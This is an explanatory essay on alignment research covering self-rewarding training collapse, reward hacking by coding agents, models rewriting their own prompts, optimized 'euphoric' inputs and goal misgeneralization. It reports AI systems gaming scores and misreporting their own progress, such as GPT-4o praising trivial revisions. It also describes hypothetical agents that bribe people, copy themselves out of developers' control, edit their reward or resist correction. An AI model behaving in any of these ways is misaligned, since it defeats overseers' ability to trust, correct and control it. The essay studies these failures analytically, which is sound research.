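Self-rewarding training uses a model's judgement to change the model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. Without using an answer key, they gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one and 0 to the rest.

At first, rewarding the model for agreeing with itself raised its accuracy on new competition problems, roughly doubling it at the peak. On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy was as high as with training on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text ending in the same answer for every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because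 its answers always agree.

A model can give a wrong answer even after its own reasoning has reached the right one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of similar training on science problems. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve, and another asked for the top speed of a wheel. The model's written reasoning reached the right answers, 68.4 grams and a correct formula, but its final answer to both was "0". The model discarded the right answers because the training had rewarded only agreement.

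He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the underlying process mathematically. Suppose that a model gives its most common answer with probability p, and that β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from its current behavior. If a round of training fully optimized the reward, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

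With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Each step of actual training moves only part of this distance. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training makes the model more certain of its favorite answer even when it is wrong. He et al. also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's default answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

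They then compared five self-generated rewards on larger sets of problems. Almost every setting they tried ended in decline, and the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. One reward was the total probability of an answer, which falls with every extra word, so the model's answers became too short. Two others rewarded average certainty, and the model began to repeat itself because repetitive text is easy to predict.

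The same thing happens in programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that rewarding models for confidence helped early on, but responses then shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Under a standard training method, they stayed at about 5,300. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), the confidence of two small models kept rising while their accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero.

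Several changes delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the decline, and taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model kept training stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that checks a model's answers against its answers to a rephrased version of the question. Voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but dropped sharply under ordinary majority voting.

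The collapse also did not occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 problems of the test it was about to take. Once the model gives the same answer to a problem every time, all its attempts earn the same reward, so it learns nothing more from that problem. A large training set keeps supplying new problems, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to raise the reward.

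The diamond agent's values stay the same while it searches, but in these collapses training changes the voters along with the answers, so high reward becomes easier to get. A planner that considered rewiring its own diamond concept would judge the plan by its present values and reject it. Self-rewarding training lacks this safeguard because the model never predicts what training will turn it into or decides whether to continue.

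### Why wrong votes can still teach

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that training on unchecked votes can work because each training step combines many problems. They found that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and that the rest comes from the other problems in the batch. Wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct labels tend to push it the same way.

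They tested this by reversing some of the correct labels. Reversing 20% at random did not change the expected direction of the update. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced the update's similarity to the correct direction from 1 to 0.29, where 0 means unrelated. When the rule reversed 31%, the similarity was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from right answers.

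Wilson and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on its own votes for 20 steps. At the start, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems outside the training set. By the end it was right on 13 of those 66, and few of the other 68 had become wrong. On a broader test of 500 problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose by 24 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26 points from training on correct answers. The accuracy of the most common answer rose by only 3 points, compared with 10 from training on correct answers. So the model mostly learned to give its most common answer more reliably, but it also corrected some of those answers. The run was too short to show whether the model would later have collapsed.

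This result is more reassuring about training than about planning. Training averages over many judgements, so independent errors cancel, but a planner that picks the single top-rated plan still faces the optimizer's curse. Even in training, errors don't cancel if they are all in the same direction, as they would be if an agent mistook clear stones for diamonds in every laboratory.

Self-judging is more promising where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding a formula for an integral can take a long search, but a computer can check a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. A reward based on such checks depends much less on how confident the model is. He et al. report that training on them keeps improving a model without the usual collapse, though they regard the evidence as preliminary.

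### Searching through chains of reasoning

Search guided by a learned score is now common in mathematics and similar subjects. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is right, and used it to choose among many solutions. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Later scorers rate each step of the reasoning, so a search can abandon a bad line of reasoning early. Beam search, for example, keeps a few partial solutions, extends each in several ways and keeps the best of the results.

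Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. One was the model's own confidence in its text, and the other was a separate network trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. The widest search kept four partial solutions and chose among up to 16 continuations at each step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without search and with the widest search.

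| Model | Own confidence | Trained step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 → 71.4 | 71.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 → 54.3 | 59.2 → 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 → 38.5 | 42.3 → 51.2 |

Searching for the text that the model scored as most natural did not improve results and may have made them worse. The declines for Llama and Mistral aren't much larger than the margins of error, but individual cases show how they could arise. On one biology question, the search dropped the right line of reasoning for a wrong one that scored 0.009 higher. In the 25 examined cases where wide search replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong answer consistently had the higher score.

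Dalal and colleagues also derive a limit on how many candidates are worth considering:

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²),

where Δ is the advantage of a right step over a wrong one and σ is the size of the scorer's random errors. If the two are equal, the limit is about 3 candidates. If Δ is twice σ it is about 8, and if Δ is three times σ it is about 91, so a slightly better scorer can support a much wider search.

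The formula marks roughly where the best of the wrong candidates starts to outscore the right one, which isn't necessarily where search becomes harmful. The derivation assumes one right candidate, many equally wrong ones and independent errors of the same size. Under those assumptions, the right candidate is always more likely to get the top score than any particular wrong one, so choosing by score beats choosing at random however many candidates there are. If wide search does make Llama worse than no search, random noise can't be the whole explanation, and Llama's confidence must tend to favor wrong steps.

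The trained scorer helped at every width that Dalal and colleagues tested. They did not look for the width at which it stops helping, because a single run at width four took about a week per subject. A search can also fail because it is too narrow. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search discards every solution with the right first step unless it keeps more than 2^(H/2 − 1) partial solutions, where H is the number of steps, or about half a million for a 40-step solution. These cases require a wider search or a different method.

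Checking answers can be a better use of computation than more search. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), agents answered hard questions by searching the web. For one model, GLM-4.5, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 32 and taking a vote raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%, but took about 560 more tool calls. Adding a verifier raised accuracy faster than adding more search.

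### Models that revise themselves

An earlier study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues, which *SpecBench* (2026) includes as an appendix, had agents repeatedly rewrite code to raise a score that came from running the code rather than from the model's own judgement. In 73.8% of the attempts on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another, the score rose without any gain on the real task. As a possible remedy, the researchers had the agent criticize its own work at random moments or after a suspiciously large jump in the score.

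In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) used no outside score. Six models could rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with no instructions, drafted some, tested them in conversations with another copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared itself finished. Stroganov asked the models to improve themselves in some runs and to make themselves happier in others, and gave them no goal in the rest. Each model had nine runs, nearly all limited to 20 rounds.

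| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 2.8 |

The Claude models usually stopped within a few rounds. In several runs Opus wrote, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" When Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit, it went on for 101 rounds without stopping. One of its revisions kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives, but GPT-4o called the result a remarkable evolution.

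Stroganov then checked whether the changes from the improvement runs had helped, for every model except Gemini. Each model answered one of its own test questions under the old instructions and again under the new ones. It then chose the better answer without knowing which was which, and the choice counted only if it stayed the same with the answers in reverse order. GPT-4o had no stable preference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version eight times and the new one three times. Opus preferred the new version seven times out of ten, but mostly when the old version had no instructions. The two Claude models made only six later changes, which split evenly between better, worse and no different.

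GPT-5.1's changes were therefore errors by its own standard. When it compared its answers blind, it could tell that many of the changes had made them worse, but its testing had missed this. The models wrote 631 notes on their tests and decisions without considering that a difference between two drafts might be due to chance, and none repeated a test to find out. In Hebbar's version of the reflective argument, an agent knows that its evaluations are imperfect and plans accordingly, which these models were free to do but didn't.

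Opus does provide some support for Turner. It rejected most of its own drafts and sometimes caught its own mistakes. In one test, the copy being examined complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared too often in its instructions. The copy running the test pointed out that the word wasn't there, and the first copy admitted it had made the criticism up.

But Opus may have stopped early out of a trained habit of restraint, rather than to avoid plans that would fool it. No run offered it a tempting plan that its values overrated. Stroganov ran each condition only three times, on models from 2024 and 2025, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. The study also measured the values that the models wrote into their instructions, which may differ from the values they act on.

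A fresh reading, a blind comparison and a second copy that disputed a false claim all worked as checks in these experiments. A reflective agent could learn to use these checks routinely, and they would protect it from errors caused by chance or a misleading conversation. They would not help if every copy of the agent valued clear quartz as much as diamond, because a fresh copy would approve the quartz too.

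## What happens when a learned concept or preference is maximized directly

Researchers can search for the input that most strongly activates a learned concept, such as the concept of a diamond. They have run such searches on image classifiers, the preferences of language models, and the brains of monkeys and people. Because the experimenters run these searches from outside, the results can show which inputs a concept overrates, but not whether an agent with that concept would look for those inputs itself.

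### Searching for the picture that excites a unit most

An image classifier is a network made of many units, each of which produces a number for any picture. Some units respond to simple patterns such as stripes, and the output units respond to whole classes, such as school buses. Activation maximization looks for the picture x that makes one unit's activation f(x) as large as possible. The method, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out, starts from some picture and repeats the update

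x ← x + η ∂f/∂x.

The derivative measures how much the activation would rise if a given pixel became slightly brighter, and η is the step size. Only the picture changes, while the network stays the same. The search stops after a set number of steps, usually at a local peak.

Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input, a and b, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Its activation is 3a − 2b, so a gray picture with both pixels at 0.5 gives an activation of 0.5. With η at 0.1, the first step moves the pixels to 0.8 and 0.3, and the activation rises to 1.8. Two steps later, a has reached 1 and b has reached 0, the limits of their range, and the activation is 3. The search ends there even if no training picture had one pixel fully bright and the other black.

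In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used both this method and an evolutionary search, which mutates pictures and keeps those that score best. Many of the resulting pictures looked like television static or abstract patterns, yet classifiers labeled them as ordinary objects, often with more than 99% confidence. One classifier labeled a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus.

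Nguyen and his colleagues then tried to fix this by giving the fooling pictures a class of their own and retraining the networks. For a classifier of everyday objects, the median confidence that evolution could reach with new pictures fell from 88% to 12%. Retraining didn't help with a classifier of handwritten digits, where evolution kept finding new fooling pictures even after many rounds.

### How the pictures came to look natural

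Results today often look much more like the real thing, for two quite different reasons.

Researchers restrict the search because a search over raw pixels can exploit fine detail that rarely occurs in photographs. *SALVE* (2025) describes common countermeasures. The search randomly transforms the picture at every step, so a pattern that works in only one exact position loses its advantage. It also subtracts penalties from the score for large pixel values and for abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) instead builds the picture from layers at several resolutions and adjusts them all together. It finds that the same optimization can produce either adversarial patterns or natural-looking images, depending on how the search treats coarse and fine detail.

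Other methods rely on a second network that has learned what pictures normally look like. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words to put in a prompt for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so every candidate image is one the generator would normally produce. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) starts from an image that is already biased toward the chosen feature, whereas older methods start from noise. Zhao and Wang's *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) removes the separate search for each picture. Its generator controls the target's activation better than a recent competing method and produces more realistic images.

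None of these restrictions changes the concept, so the static would still score as highly as before, but the search no longer reaches it. Turner expects experience to protect an agent's planning in a similar way.

Adversarial training, by contrast, changes the concept itself. Trainers alter each training picture slightly, in whatever way most misleads the classifier, then train the classifier to label the altered picture correctly. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) notes that the gradients of such a classifier align well with human perception. Following them toward a class therefore tends to add features that people recognize. A search that maximizes this kind of concept goes wrong less easily, even without a generator to keep the pictures realistic. But trainers normally allow only small alterations, and the training gives no guarantee about inputs further from the training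 pictures.

A realistic image also doesn't prove that the agent's concept is correct. If the diamond agent's concept responds to any clear stone, a search restricted to realistic pictures might return a photograph of quartz. This error would be harder to notice than static because the quartz could be mistaken for a diamond.

### Inputs that a language model prefers to everything else

A preference is closer to a value than a concept like "school bus" is. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, applied the same kind of search to language models' preferences and called the resulting inputs "euphorics".

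They first had to turn preferences into numbers. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how they put pairs of experiences into a model's context, such as two conversations written as if the model had taken part in them. They asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad" and allowed only the answers A and B. From many such choices they estimated a utility μ for each experience, along with a spread σ for how variable the model's valuation was. In the usual form of this statistical model, the probability of choosing A over B is

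Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A has a utility of 1, B has a utility of 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose A about 92% of the time.

Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce euphoric text, meaning descriptions that a model would choose in a hypothetical comparison. The text for Qwen 2.5 72B begins with "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves" and goes on to children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. It describes an ordinary pleasant afternoon that most people would like, but in some contrived comparisons, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life.

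The researchers adjusted the pixels of a 256-by-256 image to make a model prefer it as strongly as possible. The resulting images look like colored noise to people, but models describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas, hearts, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a blog's walk-through of the paper, reports how strong the preference is. For the vision model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the search started from an image that scored about −2, passed the score of the best natural image after roughly 75 of its 500 steps, and settled near 4.5. When the researchers had models rank 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured". The images also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made their writing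 more cheerful, although the search had used only the forced choices. Scores on standard ability tests hardly changed, so the images weren't simply confusing the models.

An image made for one model had little or no effect on another. This is consistent with *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), which warns that an unrestricted search over pixels can find patterns that exploit the quirks of a particular model, and that such images transfer poorly. Even if several models share a preference for images of kittens, static that one model classifies as kittens has little effect on the others.

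If a model mistakes static for kittens, part of the error is a false perception, which the model might want to correct. But misperception can't easily explain the whole effect, because the static also outscored the best real pictures. And a model that prefers a pleasant afternoon to a human life has read the description correctly but values the afternoon too much.

### Whether models seek out what they overrate

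The researchers also tested whether models would repeatedly choose euphoric images. A model faced four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to good natural images, one to poor natural images and one to images optimized to be as unpleasant as possible. The model had to learn by trial which was which, trying each option once in the first four rounds and then choosing freely. Over 100 rounds, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the euphoric option 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

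Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, also reports that models became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them further exposure. The effect was small, usually under 10 percentage points and mostly under 5.

These models learned to return to an input that they overrate, which counts against the idea that a system will naturally avoid such inputs. But they had no particular reason to avoid the static, because picking it didn't harm anything they cared about. Turner's reflective agent, by contrast, expects a misleading input to leave it with fewer diamonds. An outside optimizer had also done the work of searching for and creating the images over hundreds of steps, so the models only had to choose them.

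It is also uncertain what the forced choices measure. Williams argues that they could reflect preferences, judgements of value or role-play, even if the model has no state that works like pleasure. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, similarly told Gioino that a model might be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

Whether the models act on the preference that the researchers maximized matters more for the argument about planners than whether they feel anything. A simple probe of the models' internal activity predicted 82.9% of their choices, close to the 84.6% that the fitted utilities predicted. But as Williams points out, the researchers didn't alter that activity to see whether the choices would change. In a separate study, Gilg and colleagues did. When they strengthened an internal "preference" direction in Gemma-3-27B, the model picked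 tasks it would otherwise have passed over. The same intervention had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the direction left natural choices essentially unchanged. A direction like this may therefore be only one of the things that determine a model's choices, and an input that maximizes it needn't score highly on the others.

The four-option test is better evidence on this point, because it records what the models did. Williams writes that Ren and colleagues never tested whether a model would act to get more of a good state, but this experiment seems to test that, at least for images.

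### Gull chicks, monkeys and human eyes

Animals, like artificial networks, can respond more strongly to unnatural inputs than to natural ones. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers will try to sit on an artificial egg far larger than their own. Biologists call these inputs supernormal stimuli. The chick's response works well on real bills, but its ancestors encountered no others, so nothing selected against a stronger response to something else.

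Researchers can search for such stimuli systematically with a computer model of the brain. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this in 2019 for V4, a visual area in macaque monkeys. They trained a model to predict how sites in V4 respond to pictures, searched for pictures with the highest predicted response, and showed them to the monkeys. The targeted sites fired about 40% more than they did for natural images. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) extends the method to people in brain scanners, where images optimized to activate a chosen visual region reliably did so.

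Some brain cells, like the units of a classifier, respond most strongly to pictures that don't occur in nature. Cells in V4 respond to features such as shapes and textures, so strong firing doesn't necessarily mean that a monkey mistakes the picture for something else or wants to see it again.

Other experiments tested human perception directly. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that mislead several artificial networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People also made more mistakes on these pictures. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) let people look for as long as they liked. The researchers changed each pixel by as little as 2 steps on a scale of 255 and asked, for instance, which of two pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance.

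Chong Guo and colleagues (2022) designed small changes to images to disrupt neurons in a higher visual area of macaques, and found the neurons about as easy to disrupt as the units of adversarially trained networks. The brain's reliability may therefore not come from unusually robust neurons. If people seldom fall for such images in daily life, one reason may be that hardly anyone can make them.

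### Whether people show that robust values are unnecessary

Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner to develop the theory that values guide search, thinks cases like these show that AI systems don't have to withstand every input to be safe. Human values aren't robust to every input either, yet people get by because they don't try to find whatever would most inflate their own judgements. Similarly, ChatGPT has many weaknesses that a determined user can exploit, but it doesn't steer itself toward them, so most users never run into them. People also know that they are fallible. If a genie offered someone a book optimized to be as convincing as possible, that person would have good reason to distrust it before reading it.

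Much everyday behavior supports this. Most people avoid heroin even after hearing how intensely pleasant it can be, because they can predict what it would do to the rest of their lives. Some gamblers ask casinos to ban them. These people are protecting what they value from a part of themselves that would rate an option too highly, much as Turner expects a reflective agent to do.

But the protection often fails once someone has been exposed. Many people with an addiction sincerely want to stop and can't, so foreseeing a mistake isn't always enough to prevent it. Williams notes that liking and wanting depend on different brain networks in mammals, and that a person can strongly desire something, get it and feel little or no pleasure. A motive can therefore keep driving behavior after its object stops being rewarding. Pope can answer that addiction affects a minority and that a better-designed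 mind might not have this split between wanting and liking. Addiction is still a difficult case for the view that an agent's other values will keep a strong motive in check.

Food is a milder case, but it affects nearly everyone. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) at the US National Institutes of Health had 20 adults live in a clinic and eat ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for another two. The meals offered on the two diets were matched for calories, sugar, fat and fiber, and people could eat as much as they wanted. They ate about 500 calories more per day on the ultra-processed diet, even though they rated the two diets as similarly pleasant. The participants hadn't searched for food that would make them overeat, but food companies test many recipes and keep the ones that sell, so a market can do that searching. An AI planner can run the same kind of search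 against its own learned preferences.

People do sometimes search for things that satisfy a preference without providing what it evolved to track, when they don't consider the result a mistake. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to fruit and other sources of energy. Chemists have since looked for substances that taste sweet but provide almost no energy, and millions of people knowingly buy them. A diet drink lacks the energy that made the taste useful to our ancestors, but its drinkers don't feel fooled, and many prefer it because it lacks the calories. An AI's designers are in roughly the same position as evolution in this example, except that they have intentions that can be disappointed. Human caution about heroin gives designers no reason to expect an AI to avoid a substitute that is easier to get and that it likes just as much.

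Human experience may also provide little evidence about stronger search. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, suggested in 2018 that human values, like machine learning systems, could have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. He worried that even helpful AIs might give people so much power, or put them in such new situations, that their values would stop applying or would give more or less random answers. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what someone most wants might, in effect, be searching for adversarial inputs to that person's values. It could come up with entertainment more compelling than any current video game, or a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument.

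Dai's worry is speculative, while Pope can point to how people live now. But people have so far chosen among options that they or others could think of and had the means to try, and even this fairly weak search has produced heroin and slot machines. People protect themselves mainly by recognizing a dangerous option before they try it. They can learn about heroin from what happened to earlier users, but they will have no such record for an option that an AI has just invented.

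## Whether misgeneralization and edge instantiation are one failure

According to *The technical alignment problem*, intelligence is mostly a matter of coming up with new ideas, and new ideas are where an AI's value function is "most out on a limb and prone to error". The value function can rate them only by their resemblance to things that earned reward before. If so, goal misgeneralization and edge instantiation may be two parts of one failure, in which an AI invents new options and its value function misjudges them.

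### The case for one failure

On one view, training leaves the value function wrong about some unfamiliar inputs, which is misgeneralization. A search then goes through many unfamiliar inputs and keeps the ones the function overrates most. These inputs look like bizarre extremes to the designers, which is edge instantiation.

The diamond agent can fail in this way even if its detector is perfect and rewards only real diamonds. Suppose it saw only bright diamonds and dull waste in training, so its value function came to rate a tray by its brightness. The brightest tray of diamonds it can make rates 6. If it compares ten ordinary plans, it picks that tray, and nobody can tell that its values are wrong. If it compares 100,000 plans, it also finds polished glass under a lamp, which rates 20, and picks that instead. With a shorter search or a correct value function, it would have picked the diamonds,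 so this failure requires both the error and the search.

Shah and colleagues tell a longer story of this kind about a hypothetical programming assistant. People approve its code changes by clicking a "merge" button, and it learns to want the clicks instead of useful code. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get them. After reading widely on the internet, it finds that stealing billions of dollars and bribing people to click works better. Shah and colleagues don't expect events to happen this way, but the story starts with a misgeneralized goal and ends with a plan about as extreme as the tiny smiley faces.

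The usual categories also depend on facts that may never have affected the agent. Suppose glass never appeared in training. The agent's choice of glass is goal misgeneralization if the detector would have rejected glass, because the reward was right, but it looks like specification gaming if the detector would have accepted it. *Outer vs inner misalignment* avoids this problem by classifying misbehavior according to whether it was caused by incorrect rewards during training or by the inductive biases that shaped how the agent generalized. The detector never gave a reward for glass, so the choice is a failure of generalization in both cases.

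### The case for two

A goal can misgeneralize without any search for extremes, as it did in CoinRun. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent in a grid world earns reward for apples and loses it when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and then let it run for 200. During the longer run it often destroyed all the monsters, so its own success put it in a situation it had rarely seen in training. It went on collecting shields anyway and missed apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, did not have this problem.

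The same can happen in the diamond laboratory. In training, the laboratory has one press, which makes clear diamonds, and the agent learns to value clear stones. Later the owners adjust the press to make yellow diamonds and install a second machine that makes clear quartz for watches. Each morning the agent can tend only one of the machines. It rates five yellow diamonds at 1 and five pieces of quartz at 5, so it tends the quartz machine, and the detector correctly gives it no reward. Searching harder would make no difference, because the agent has only two options and has already compared them.

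An agent can also reach an extreme with values that match its reward exactly. This time the owners want gemstones, but they wrote a reward that counts real diamonds of any size. The press can grow 10 grams of diamond a month. Ten stones of one gram would score 10, and 10,000 stones of one milligram would score 10,000, so the agent makes diamond dust. Its value function predicts the reward correctly in every situation, so nothing has misgeneralized. *The technical alignment problem* repeats a similar story about a Soviet shoe factory that earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, and turned out huge numbers of tiny children's shoes.

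In all these cases the agent's values differ from its designers' intentions, so someone could still argue that they are a single failure. But nearly every alignment failure fits that description, and it doesn't help the designers decide whether to fix the reward, the training or the search.

The inputs that a search exploits are also not always the unfamiliar ones. In Bakshi and Bose's window task, most of the situations the robot entered were unlike its training data even without search, yet searching harder helped. But in Tian and colleagues' two-room task, the predicted endings of the planner's failing plans were as close to the training data as real images were, with one exception. Those failures came from a world model and not from learned values, but they show that a search can exploit an error on inputs that appear similar to the training data.

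### Byrnes on training too little and too much

Steven Byrnes relates the failures differently in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He considers a future AI that keeps learning for as long as it runs. Its desires are updated by a learning process he calls sculpting, which gradually brings the value function closer to the reward function. Stopping this process too soon may leave the agent with desires that only happened to fit its early experience, which is goal misgeneralization. If sculpting continues, the desires also come to fit the reward function's mistakes, which is specification gaming. For example, an agent rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to force people to give it.

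Under the value function's update rule, further training can correct an error or make it worse, depending on whether the reward is accurate. The diamond agent originally assigned a tray full of glass a value of 9, so the glass plan scored 8.1 against 5.4 for repairing the press. Suppose the agent fills the tray, the detector correctly gives no reward, and the next state has a value of zero. With a step size of 0.1, the tray's value falls from 9 to 8.1. After four such trays it is about 5.9, so the glass plan scores 5.3 and the agent goes back to repairing the press. Suppose instead that the detector misclassifies the glass as diamonds and gives a reward of 20 for the tray. The same rule raises the tray's value from 9 to 10.1, and further trays push it toward 20.

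Developers could try to stop the updates at the right moment. They often do this with ordinary networks, which tend to learn the true pattern before the noise in the data. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, hoped in 2020 that something similar might work for values, because an agent might learn a fairly simple model of what people want before it learned the complicated details of how they collect their data.

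Byrnes doubts that the agent would learn the intended value first. Avoiding misleading people isn't obviously simpler than avoiding getting caught, since both require the agent to model what other people believe. He expects the agent to learn the bad value first, as with the AI that wanted Hugh's approval. The agent's values would then be wrong from the first update, and there would be no good moment to stop.

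He is more interested in blocking some updates and allowing others, which is how he thinks human compassion works. On his account, the brain learns how to feel about other people from encounters with those who are present. It applies those feelings to absent people too but doesn't revise them in their absence. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when they could get away with it. Designers might similarly find the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AI, turn it into a very strong desire, and prevent training from weakening it or strengthening a competing desire.

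Stopping updates has dangers of its own. The agent's final values depend on what it happened to learn first, which makes them hard to predict. Byrnes considers this minor compared with the danger that a concept such as flourishing will change its meaning as the agent learns more about the world. People judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions. An AI that has only the concept can't do that, so it might make blatant mistakes. One reader objected that language models such as Claude Opus already reason through fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes answers this sort of objection by saying that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so even strange futures may be familiar to a language model. He describes the choice as "pick your poison" and offers no way out of the dilemma.

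### When acting on an error corrects it

An agent that keeps learning can often recover from misgeneralization by itself. If it carries out a plan that it overrates, the reward it then receives lowers its estimate, as happened with the four trays of glass. Search helps because it leads the agent to the plans it overrates, whose estimates most need lowering. An underrated plan, though, may stay underrated forever because the agent never tries it. Correcting the planner's own choices also worked for Bakshi and Bose, whose drawer robot improved most when half of the labels came from the planner's behavior.

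Byrnes makes an exception for acts that the agent or its designers can't undo. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, he writes that an agent might copy itself out of its developers' control or edit its own reward function. The reward function may then lower the value of that plan, but too late to prevent the act.

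Shah and colleagues observed both a recovery and a permanent loss in a simple game. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It learned continuously, and nobody reset the game. At first, chopping faster always earned more reward, so the agent became good at chopping and usually cut down every tree. It then earned almost no reward for a long time, because the trees grew back very slowly. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing and did well again. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and nothing it learned afterwards could help. A diamond agent that sold its press to buy glass would also be unable to recover by learning.

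The other exception is deliberate avoidance, as when people refuse an addictive drug. Their brain's reward system would rate the drug highly, but they choose by their learned values, which rate the plan of taking it as bad. Some addicted people take medicines that make the drug or drink less rewarding, which Byrnes compares to an agent editing its own reward function. The programmer who wrote that function would find the agent preventing its own training from working.

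The agent that tends the quartz machine could do the same. If it predicts that a month at the diamond press would leave it less fond of clear stones, it has a reason to stay away from the press. Its values would then stay wrong because it would miss the experience that would correct them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyze agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may refuse to learn, or may steer the learning toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent can't steer it like this, and "uninfluenceable" if it learns the reward function only by learning facts about the environment.

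Byrnes expects agents with long-term goals to resist changes to their desires by default. He gives the example of a man leading a disarmament project who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But he doesn't think resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change over the decades. An agent could likewise have other desires that lead it to accept correction, or even seek it.

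Correction also requires a reward that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. A detector can't provide that for questions it wasn't built to settle, such as whether a thin layer of diamond on a ceramic core counts as a diamond. The agent still has to answer these questions somehow, and no reward will correct a wrong answer.

### Whether opposite remedies mean separate failures

Byrnes's two failures, misgeneralization and specification gaming, are both gaps between what an agent values and what its designers meant. Training cures one and worsens the other, but this doesn't prove that they are separate failures. Underexposed and overexposed photographs also need opposite corrections, even though both have the wrong exposure.

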